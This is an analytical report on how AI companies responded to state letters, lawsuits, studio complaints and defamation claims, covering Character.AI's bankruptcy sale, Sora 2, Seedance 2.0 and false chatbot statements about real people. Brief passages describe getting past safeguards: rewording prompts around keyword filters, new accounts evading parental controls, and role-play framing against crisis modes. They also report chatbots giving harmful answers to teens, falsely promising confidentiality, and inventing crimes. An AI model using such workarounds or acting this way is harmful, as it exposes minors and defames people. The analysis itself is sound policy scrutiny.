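Few companies replied publicly. OpenAI started introducing age prediction four days after the deadline, but it had announced the plan three months before the letter. No company is known to have accepted the audits on the terms the attorneys general proposed. It isn't surprising that companies conceded age limits first, since these restrict only some customers, while an auditor who can publish freely might embarrass a company in front of all of them.

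### Whether the letters caused the changes

Several changes followed a letter within days, but lawsuits, press reports and new laws were arriving in the same weeks:

| Change | Letters and orders shortly before | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's limits on teenage chats, 29 August 2025 | Hawley's inquiry on 15 August; the 44 attorneys general on 25 August | The Reuters leak; a Common Sense Media test of Meta's assistant, reported on 28 August |
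| OpenAI's promise of parental controls, 26 August 2025 | The 44 attorneys general, one day earlier | The Raine lawsuit, the same day |
| OpenAI's plan for age prediction, 16 September 2025 | California and Delaware on 5 September; the FTC on 11 September | The Senate hearing, the same day |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended teenage chat, 29 October 2025 | The FTC's orders, with answers due around then | More family lawsuits in September; a California chatbot law on 13 October; a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors on 28 October |

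The lawsuit is a much better explanation for OpenAI's promise than the August letter. A company is unlikely to plan parental controls in a day, and OpenAI wrote its blog post in response to reports of people in crisis. At Meta, the leaked guidelines probably mattered more than the letter they prompted, because the company had begun removing the worst passages before any official wrote to it.

When Character.AI announced the ban, it cited recent news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat affects teenagers. This is the best direct evidence that official pressure helped bring about the ban, although several families were suing the company, which gave it good reasons not to name the lawsuits as its motive. The ban went beyond what the attorneys general had asked for in August and what the new California law required. That law makes operators of companion chatbots have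 a suicide protocol, remind minors that they are talking to a machine and keep sexually explicit material from them, but it lets minors keep chatting. The Senate bill, introduced only the day before the announcement, would have gone as far as the company did.

xAI provides a useful comparison because it received both letters from the attorneys general. Weeks after the second, it and X launched the image-editing feature that Grok used to undress strangers, apparently including minors. At that point xAI had faced no lawsuit over a child's death and no leak like Meta's. One company proves little, but xAI's conduct fits the view that a general letter has little effect on a company that isn't already in trouble.

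The letters probably still mattered as part of a wider threat. Kentucky sued within months of them, and companies could see that both Democratic and Republican states were interested. But lawsuits seem to have had more effect than the letters at OpenAI and Character.AI, as did press coverage at Meta. The letter from California and Delaware may be an exception, because OpenAI needed something from the attorneys general who signed it.

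### Independent tests of the new safeguards

In October 2025, soon after OpenAI introduced parental controls, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. Age prediction is partly a response to that problem, since it means OpenAI doesn't automatically treat a new account as an adult's.

A year later, OpenAI's safeguards still let many harmful answers through. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October 2026 test with four ChatGPT accounts, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, all registered to simulated 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account. The researchers judged 49 of 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They also asked about suicide and self-harm to see whether OpenAI would warn the parents. The British and Irish parents got an alert within 15 minutes,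 but the American and Canadian parents got none in at least five days of checking after the test.

Four accounts are too few to show that the alerts work better in Europe, and the 41% depends on how the researchers defined harm and which questions they chose. The missed alerts are harder to dismiss because OpenAI didn't have to guess who was using the accounts. Each account listed a child's true age and was already linked to a parent, yet the alerts failed in two of the four cases.

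Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, reached a similar verdict the same month. After extensive testing, it rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Together, the two tests are decent evidence that the teenage version still has serious gaps. They don't show whether it is safer than the ChatGPT of early 2025, because neither tester ran the same questions on the older version.

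There is less public evidence about Character.AI's ban. In January 2026 the Consumer Federation of America tested the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on the site, and all five told the researcher that the conversation was confidential (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*). The ban wasn't meant to fix this, but the test shows that characters kept making a false and dangerous promise after the company had described its child safety measures as extraordinary.

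### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs and potential litigation, and began selling its business under court supervision. Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a list of nine conditions that any buyer would have to meet. They included effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was a warning and not yet an objection to a sale. The demand for effective age checks suggests that the states didn't trust the checks the company was using to enforce its ban.

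The states also raised the possibility of an independent privacy adviser, known in bankruptcy law as a consumer privacy ombudsman. In late October the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint one. It called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" because the wording suggested the company could sell at least some chat histories, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). The judge agreed, and Oregon announced the appointment on 18 November in *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

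By then the company had chosen an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, whose owners had registered it only the day before. It offered $10 million in cash for the app, the AI models and the users' data, and agreed to take on some liabilities. The deal depended on a court order to transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI also asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. It argued that disclosure would reveal the backer's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete, according to Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

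In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. The sale would have covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats were linked to IP addresses and risk scores for users the company had flagged. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the buyer would not have had to follow the existing privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could have resold the data. Yet the company had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The states wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

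That week the judge allowed Smirks and Pangs to open the auction, but only if Character.AI named the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

The company announced the auction result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney, which had separately objected to the site's use of its characters, won a licence to some of the company's technology for $20 million. Under the new terms, the buyer would not receive the accounts of under-18s or any data associated with them.

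The attorneys general had asked for that exclusion less than two weeks earlier. They got it much faster than they got anything from their letters, probably because they were now objecting in a court whose approval the sale needs. But the exclusion seems to depend on which accounts the company counts as belonging to minors, so children who claimed to be adults when they signed up may still have their chats transferred.

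The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the accounts have to move so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, and that the new owner will maintain its safety standards. Many adults would be upset to lose years of conversations, so the need to move accounts is real. But that need doesn't explain why the original terms left the buyer free to use the chats for other purposes. If the buyer only wants to run the app, it should be willing to accept a court order that limits it to that.

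Removing the children's accounts would not remove any models the company may have trained on their chats. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it learns where the training data came from. The attorneys general cited two cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data: WW International, which had collected children's data through a weight-loss app, and Everalbum, which had used people's photographs for face recognition. Character.AI told its bidder that it keeps records of where each model's training data came from, so the court could check them before deciding. But destroying the models would remove much of what the buyer is paying for and leave less money for creditors.

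The states also worry that a new owner could reverse the limits on minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Character.AI adopted its ban voluntarily, so the ban would bind a buyer only if the sale terms required it. The judge had not approved the sale by early December, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

### The prosecutors' letter on gun violence

On 3 December 2026 Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of American state and local prosecutors, also sent letters, signed by 21 prosecutors, to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snap, X and Character.AI. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the prosecutors cited two suicides, including Setzer's, and a shooting in British Columbia in February in which an 18-year-old killed eight people,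 five of them schoolchildren.

The prosecutors want chatbots to refuse help with illegally modifying guns, building untraceable ones or avoiding background checks. If a user mentions firearms and shows violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to switch to a crisis mode that the user can't turn off by calling the conversation a role play. They also want human reviewers to check high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams. Companies would have to publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them continually. The prosecutors asked for meetings but set no deadline. None of the companies had replied publicly when the letters became known.

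The district attorneys' letter is less threatening than one from an attorney general, because district attorneys mainly prosecute crimes and it isn't obvious what crime a company commits when its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Florida's attorney general, who accuses OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University, is seeking a new law with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. This may mean that existing law is a weak basis for such cases.

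The demand to involve the police is the hardest to judge. OpenAI had closed the British Columbia attacker's account months before the shooting, but its reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning" and did not alert the police. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooting. The company later told Canadian lawmakers that it had changed its rules and would now refer such a case to the police. A lower threshold might have prevented those deaths, but it would send police to the homes of many people who were never going to hurt anyone, and some teenagers in distress would stop telling a chatbot, or anybody, how they felt. The crisis mode has fewer drawbacks, and researchers could easily test it by starting a conversation about guns and suicide and then claiming it was for a story.

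## Film studios and performers: demands over AI video and characters

A film studio's cease-and-desist letter, like the prosecutors' letter about guns, does not bind an AI company. But a studio can sue as soon as it finds a copied character, and it owns characters that the company may want to license. OpenAI, ByteDance, Google and Character.AI all changed a product or took down material after complaints from Hollywood. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, let the dispute go to court.

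### Sora 2's rule for characters

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025, with an app for sharing the results. Living people had to opt in before anyone could put them in a video, but copyright owners had to opt out. Barkin (2025) explains in *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* that owners had to opt out separately for each character because OpenAI accepted no blanket refusals.

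Users were soon making videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario (Jackson, *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, 2025). NPR (2025) showed one of SpongeBob preparing illegal drugs. OpenAI had evidently expected objections, because it reportedly gave some studios and talent agencies the chance to opt out before the launch. The copyright lawyer Jason Bloom considered the opt-out approach unusual because companies typically have to get explicit permission first (Haynes Boone, *Bloom in CNBC on OpenAI’s Copyright Gamble*, 2025).

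The opt-out rule lasted three days as announced policy. On 3 October, Altman's *Sora update #1* promised copyright owners "more granular control" over their characters, including the power to forbid any use. This was close to the opt-in rule for people. He also offered them a share of future revenue and warned that some videos that should be blocked would still get through. He wrote that OpenAI had spent "a lot of time discussing this before launch", so the original rule was deliberate.

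The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, did not object publicly until 6 October, after that promise was made, so private pressure is a better explanation for it. Altman said he was hearing from many rights-holders, and Cartoon Brew reported that agencies and studios had told clients to opt out and that lawyers were predicting lawsuits. The MPA wanted more than a promise of better controls "soon". Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement "remains their responsibility – not rightsholders'".

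An opt-out rule has some merit, since some owners like fan videos and asking every owner in advance would take years. Altman said many were excited about "interactive fan fiction". But the rule makes owners search for uses of their material, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR that they can't feasibly find them all. Owners also seemed unenthusiastic when given a real choice. In mid-October, the lawyer Glenn Pudelka said early signs suggested they were not opting in, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers*. If so, most of the famous characters in Sora's first videos appeared only because nobody had asked their owners first.

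Japanese companies objected later and on different legal grounds. On 27 October their anti-piracy body, CODA (2025), asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' work without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints about Sora's videos. It said Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand and has no system for avoiding liability by honouring objections afterwards. GamesRadar reported that CODA was writing for 36 companies. Altman had made his promise more than three weeks earlier, but CODA still described Sora as an opt-out service. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly or changed anything specifically for CODA.

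### Performers and the dead

OpenAI already required consent to use a living person's face and voice, but Sora generated the actor Bryan Cranston's without it. Cranston went to his union, SAG-AFTRA, an option most people depicted without permission don't have. On 20 October, he and the union issued a joint statement with OpenAI and several talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards, according to Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* describes Cranston as one of the top actors leading the campaign.

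OpenAI's rule at Sora's launch protected dead people, who cannot consent, much less than living people. Users made outlandish videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers. OpenAI acted only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). It paused videos of King and let the estates of other historical figures ask for depictions to be removed or blocked, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*.

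OpenAI kept an opt-out rule for historical figures while dropping it for cartoon characters. There is a reasonable case for this, because if every video of Martin Luther King Jr. needed his family's approval, his heirs could decide who made documentaries or satire about him. But an opt-out only helps if the person has an estate and the estate notices the videos.

### The Disney licence and the end of Sora

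In December 2025 Disney became the first major studio to license its characters for Sora. The deal would let users make short videos with more than 200 of them, and Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence was to run for three years, and Disney+ would show a selection of the videos, according to Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, so OpenAI would not have paid a cash fee.

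The agreement would give OpenAI lawful access to characters its users wanted, and give Disney a stake in OpenAI and a say in how the characters appeared. Neither company would have had much reason to agree if Sora had never been able to generate Disney's characters, or if Disney had been unable to stop it. Privacy regulators and attorneys general have nothing comparable to offer a company.

OpenAI's deal with Disney collapsed within four months. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It was winding down its work with Disney, and no money had changed hands, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives closing dates of 26 April for the app and 24 September for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

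Copyright complaints don't seem to have been the main reason OpenAI shut down Sora. OpenAI was short of computing power and wanted it for other products. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Sora's daily users had fallen from about 1 million to under 500,000, while the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run. The complaints may have contributed indirectly. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says the safeguards "killed some of the interest in the app". The novelty would have worn off anyway, so it is unclear how much of the decline the safeguards caused. If the effect was large, part of Sora's early success came from faces and characters that OpenAI had no permission to use.

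### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese creator, launched its video generator Seedance 2.0 in China on 12 February 2026. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral, and Hollywood reacted much faster than it had to Sora. The Motion Picture Association (2026) condemned the service the same day for operating "without meaningful safeguards against infringement". Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter the next day. The letter accused the company of supplying Seedance with a "pirated library" of characters, including Spider-Man and Darth Vader, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SAG-AFTRA condemned the unauthorised use of its members' likenesses.

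Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony sent letters too. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards, but gave no specifics. On 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company. The MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to confirm in writing what it had done, as Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported. ByteDance's written answer, if it sent one, is not public.

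Warner Bros. said it recognised a pattern in which AI companies first use other people's characters as marketing, then add safeguards once legal pressure builds, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026). The accusation fits Sora 2 fairly well, since OpenAI had discussed the problem before launch. It also fits Seedance, because ByteDance launched it four months after the dispute over Sora and had reason to expect similar objections.

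ByteDance then reportedly shelved a worldwide launch of Seedance 2.0, planned for mid-March, while its lawyers dealt with the complaints, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*. On 17 March, US senators Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, urged ByteDance to shut the service down immediately, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026). ByteDance kept it available in China throughout, and by the end of March was releasing it abroad through its video editor, CapCut.

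The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the first release went to paying users in seven countries in Latin America and Southeast Asia. American users got it on 7 April, according to Atlas Cloud (2026), an AI vendor. ByteDance now refused to make videos from pictures of real faces, blocked copyrighted characters, and put visible and invisible watermarks on every video. Watermarks help people trace a video but don't stop anyone from making it. CapCut says in *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* that an outside partner had helped test the safeguards by trying to break them.

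### Blocking the prompt and checking the picture

A company can keep a character out of its videos with a prompt filter, one of two main methods, which checks the user's request before the model starts work. The simplest filters reject any request that contains a name on a list. They cost almost nothing to run, and a company can add a name within minutes of receiving a complaint.

A list of blocked names is a weak safeguard because the model can produce a character without the name. It learned the character's appearance from pictures and their accompanying text, so it also associates the character with a job, clothes, colours and surroundings. A user who describes a few of those traits can get the character without typing anything on the list. This may even happen by accident, because the most famous example of a type can dominate what the model has learned about that type.

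An output filter checks the finished video instead of the prompt, so it works however the prompt is worded. Another model compares frames with reference pictures of protected characters, or with the faces of people who have refused consent, and blocks the video if the match is too close. But by then the company has already paid to generate the video. It also needs reference material for every character and has to decide how close is too close. A strict threshold blocks parodies and other tall villains in black helmets, while a loose one allows a Darth Vader with a slightly different helmet. Courts also decide infringement case by case, so a company can't predict a ruling from a similarity score.

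Tests of Seedance after its relaunch found two weaknesses in its safeguards. For The Source's *Seedance 2.0's Public Launch* (2026), a reviewer tested separate checks on text, uploaded faces, and characters and brands. The text check seemed to match keywords. It rejected a request that named a violent act but allowed an indirect description of much the same scene in all four attempts. That test involved violence, so it shows how the text check worked but not how often characters got through. The Next Web reported that testers could still generate "likeness-adjacent" figures, which evoke a real person or a character without quite copying them.

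The reviewer also found that Seedance's block on sexual content worked. A company can evidently build a strong filter for content it is determined to block, although nudity is much easier to block than thousands of characters whose clothes can vary. Unlike Reuters in its tests of Grok, none of these testers measured a failure rate, so there is no good estimate of how much the new safeguards reduced copying.

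### ByteDance's agreement with the studios

On 17 August 2026 ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of shared intentions, about copyright safeguards. It covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream, which people use through the apps TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Rivkin said ByteDance had engaged constructively for months. According to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), the newer models, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, have better protection.

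The MPA's praise carries some weight, because six months earlier it had called the same company's product an engine of "systemic infringement", and its members watch for copies. But neither side has disclosed the safeguards. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* says outsiders therefore can't assess them and they could easily be loosened without notice. The agreement is also not a licence, and eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* (2026) notes that it leaves compensation unresolved. An independent illustrator whose character Seedance copies is not a party to the agreement and can't find out whether the filters cover her work.

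No studio was known to have sued ByteDance over Seedance by the time of the agreement. The Next Web suggests that a lawsuit would have been uncertain because ByteDance is largely beyond the reach of American courts. That can't fully explain the lack of a lawsuit, since Disney and two other studios had already sued MiniMax, another Chinese video company. ByteDance has large apps in the United States and hoped to sell Seedance there, so it had more to lose from a dispute than MiniMax did, and more to offer in a negotiation.

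### Disney's other disputes

Disney has pursued most of the big names in this field, which makes it possible to compare how different companies answer the same objector:

| Company | Disney's action | What the company did | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Sued with NBCUniversal, June 2025 | Fought the case | No outcome reported by February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Sued with NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery, September 2025 | No settlement known | No outcome reported by February 2026 |
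| Character.AI | Sent a letter, September 2025 | Changed how it used Disney's characters | No lawsuit by Disney reported by February 2026 |
| Google | Sent a letter, December 2025 | Reportedly removed dozens of AI videos | No lawsuit reported by February 2026 |
| ByteDance | Sent a letter, February 2026 | Delayed its foreign launch and added filters | Agreement with the MPA, August 2026 |

Character.AI removed characters at Disney's demand a month before it banned open-ended chat for teenagers, which it did only after lawsuits over children's deaths. A chatbot company loses little by removing a famous character, because users can make others. Google's response was narrower: it took down finished videos. That deals with the copies Disney found, but the model that made them can make more unless the company also changes the model or its filters.

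Disney's letters probably worked better because of the Midjourney lawsuit. It was the first by a major studio against a generative AI company, and everyone who received a letter afterwards knew that Disney was prepared to sue. Midjourney had no earlier case to warn it, but according to the studios' complaint, they had asked it to stop and it carried on. Warner Bros. Discovery later brought its own case, which the court treated as related, according to Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement*.

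### Fair use and the user's responsibility

Midjourney's defence relies partly on fair use, the American rule that allows some use of copyrighted material without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the user took and the effect on its market. Midjourney applies the argument mainly to training. Whether the pictures and videos themselves are fair use can vary from one to the next. A parody that mocks SpongeBob has a good claim, while a straightforward new adventure for him has a poor one. A company could reasonably say that no filter can tell the two apart, and that blocking the character altogether would also stop lawful speech.

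The studios reply that unlicensed videos damage a market for licences, and Disney's deal with OpenAI is evidence that such a market exists. The argument is a little circular, because companies pay for licences only if they think the law requires them to. It is still strong where a service sells videos that compete directly with what a studio licenses.

Midjourney also argues that its users are responsible, since they choose what to ask for and its terms forbid infringement. X said much the same about the people who used Grok to undress strangers. The MPA rejected the argument in its letter to ByteDance, saying the company had trained the model on studios' films, released it without safeguards, and itself "reproduced and distributed" the copies.

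The MPA has the better case when a user types a short request. The user may supply only Darth Vader's name, while the video model supplies the helmet, the cape and the way he moves. Someone using a photocopier has to bring the picture, so that person is plainly the one copying it. The companies' argument is stronger when a user uploads a picture of a character and asks the model to animate it, or tries many descriptions to get past a filter. Even then, the company chose which filters to install, and the studios point out in their complaint that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity.

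## People falsely described by a model

It is harder for an AI company to stop a chatbot from falsely calling someone a criminal than to block images of Darth Vader. A studio can show the company what the character looks like and ask for a filter, but the company has no record of the false claim that it can delete. A language model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers and generates text by repeatedly selecting a likely next word. The false sentence doesn't exist until the model produces it, and a differently worded question may produce a true answer or a new falsehood.

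Some false descriptions seem to come from a model confusing the roles of people named in accounts of a crime. Brian Hood, a mayor in the Australian state of Victoria, had reported bribery at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, but in 2023 ChatGPT described him as one of the people convicted of it. James Keene befriended a suspected serial killer in prison as part of his work for the FBI, which became the television series *Black Bird*. He is suing Google because its AI described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

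### What a company can change

The quickest remedy is a name filter, like the ones that can keep famous characters out of AI videos. Users may get around either kind of filter by describing the person or character instead. A name filter also blocks all true information about the person and about anyone else with the same name.

A company can also add a search step, so that the model reads current web pages before it answers. This helps most when reliable pages about the person exist. The model can still misread them, and what it learned in training remains when search is off.

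A company can train the model further on corrected answers, which is the only one of these remedies that changes the model itself. This may fix the answer to one wording of the question but miss others, and it is a lot of work for one person's complaint. Finally, the company can withdraw the model, which stops the falsehood on that service but takes the model away from its other users there.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

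Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 and gave it 28 days to correct the error. By early 2024 a newer version of ChatGPT no longer repeated the story, and he dropped his plan to sue. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". The same happened with several other names, including those of Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment, and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's Garante.

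The filter stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story about Hood, but it also stopped ChatGPT from saying that he had exposed the bribery. It didn't apply to the API, so developers using the same models could still get the names. Pranksters could also cut off someone else's conversation by hiding a blocked name in a picture or web page.

OpenAI said one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer", the name that drew most attention, and unblocked it within days. The company has not published a list of the names it filters or explained how a person gets on or off it. There is no known recent test of the other names, so it isn't clear how many ChatGPT still blocks.

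OpenAI had explained such blunt filtering earlier in 2024, when a public figure asked it to correct a wrong date of birth. According to noyb, which took up his case, OpenAI replied that it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date without blocking all information about him. Blocking everything is a poor remedy for a small error, though it is easier to defend when ChatGPT has falsely accused someone of murder.

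### A false murder story in Norway

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. The answer falsely described him as having killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third. It also included correct details, such as his home town and the number of his children, which would have made the story more believable to a neighbour.

In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority, arguing that EU privacy law, which Norway also applies, requires personal data to be accurate. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the murder story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model, where Holmen could not check for it. No decision had become public by early December 2026.

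Search was a better remedy for Holmen than a name filter, because people can still ask about him. But OpenAI had added search to improve ChatGPT in general, so the change is little evidence of how the company responds to complaints. Search also doesn't reliably prevent such errors. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, draw on web pages and have still led to several of the lawsuits described below.

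### The withdrawal of Gemma

Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download. Until late 2025 people could also try it in AI Studio, Google's website for developers. On 31 October Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. She had found that when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma invented a state trooper's allegation about her 1987 campaign for the state senate. "None of this is true, not even the campaign year which was actually 1998", she wrote, according to BusinessGhana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. The links Gemma gave as evidence led to error pages and unrelated articles.

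Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio hours after a Republican senator published her letter, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. The company said that Gemma was for developers and that it had never meant the public to ask it factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and copies people had already downloaded still worked. The fix was therefore partial, and it caused Google little disruption because its main chatbot, Gemini, stayed up.

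Blackburn also wanted an explanation. She wrote again on 21 November, accusing Google of failing to respond meaningfully, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025).

### Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, found in 2024 that Meta's chatbot placed him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He complained. By his account, Meta first stopped the chatbot from answering questions about him, but the claim later resurfaced in a voice feature. He sued in April 2025. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised publicly and conceded that the company's fix had not dealt with the underlying problem.

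Starbuck and Meta settled that August, and he became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. Neither side disclosed whether Meta paid him. The advisory role was an unusual remedy for a false statement of fact, since a model can wrongly accuse someone of a crime whether or not it is politically biased. The role was useful to Meta because Republicans in Washington were then accusing AI companies of bias, and few other complainants could have offered the company anything similar.

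### The warning defence in Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI won the first American libel case over a chatbot to reach a judgment. In 2023 a journalist used ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, had been accused of embezzlement. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also given the journalist its knowledge cutoff, September 2021, which was well before the complaint existed. The journalist soon found that the summary was wrong and did not publish it.

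In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, dismissed the case without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him about errors, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that the journalist also admitted he hadn't believed the summary. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that it acted with "actual malice", which American public figures have to prove. Actual malice means knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Walters had also lost nothing by the error.

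The decision seems right on these facts, but the case was an easy one for OpenAI to defend. The only known reader was a sceptical professional, and Walters had not asked OpenAI for a correction before he sued. OpenAI could truthfully argue, as it did in a court filing (OpenAI, 2023), that it had known nothing about him or the output.

Google has made the same defence more broadly. In January 2026 it told the judge in Keene's case that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). This is an awkward argument for a company that puts these answers at the top of its search page. A better version is that no company can yet guarantee that a model will never invent something about a person, and if every error led to damages, the safest course would be to stop answering questions about people.

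A regional court in Munich rejected the warning defence on 28 May 2026. Two publishers had sued Google because its AI Overviews said they ran a fraud scheme. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the judges treated the text as Google's own statement, partly because some of the claims did not appear in any of the web pages cited. If Google were not responsible for those claims, the publishers would have had nobody to sue. The judges also compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, since users have no reason to check an answer against its links when it looks complete. They barred Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. DW reported that Google said it would appeal.

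In 2024, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board concluded that warning users about errors was useful but did not satisfy the duty to keep personal data accurate. A warning isn't a complete defense under American libel law either. In a post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that a statement can be defamatory even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. Readers also can't tell from a general warning which sentences to doubt.

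### Complaints that came before the false answers

The warning defence is weakest once the person has told the company exactly what is false. Such notice is the main difference between Walters's case and Starbuck's second lawsuit, against Google. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) set out his account in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* when she refused to dismiss the case on 24 July. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was spreading falsehoods about him. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and two months later wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

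Starbuck's lawsuit concerns 22 later outputs, all from August to October 2025, after he had sent two notices to Google's legal department. They include false claims of sexual assault and a shooting. Adams noted that a refusal to retract can support a finding of actual malice. She declined to rule on the disclaimers because the court did not yet know what they said or who had seen them. She also pointed out that Delaware law, unlike the test in the Georgia case, does not require anyone to have believed the statement.

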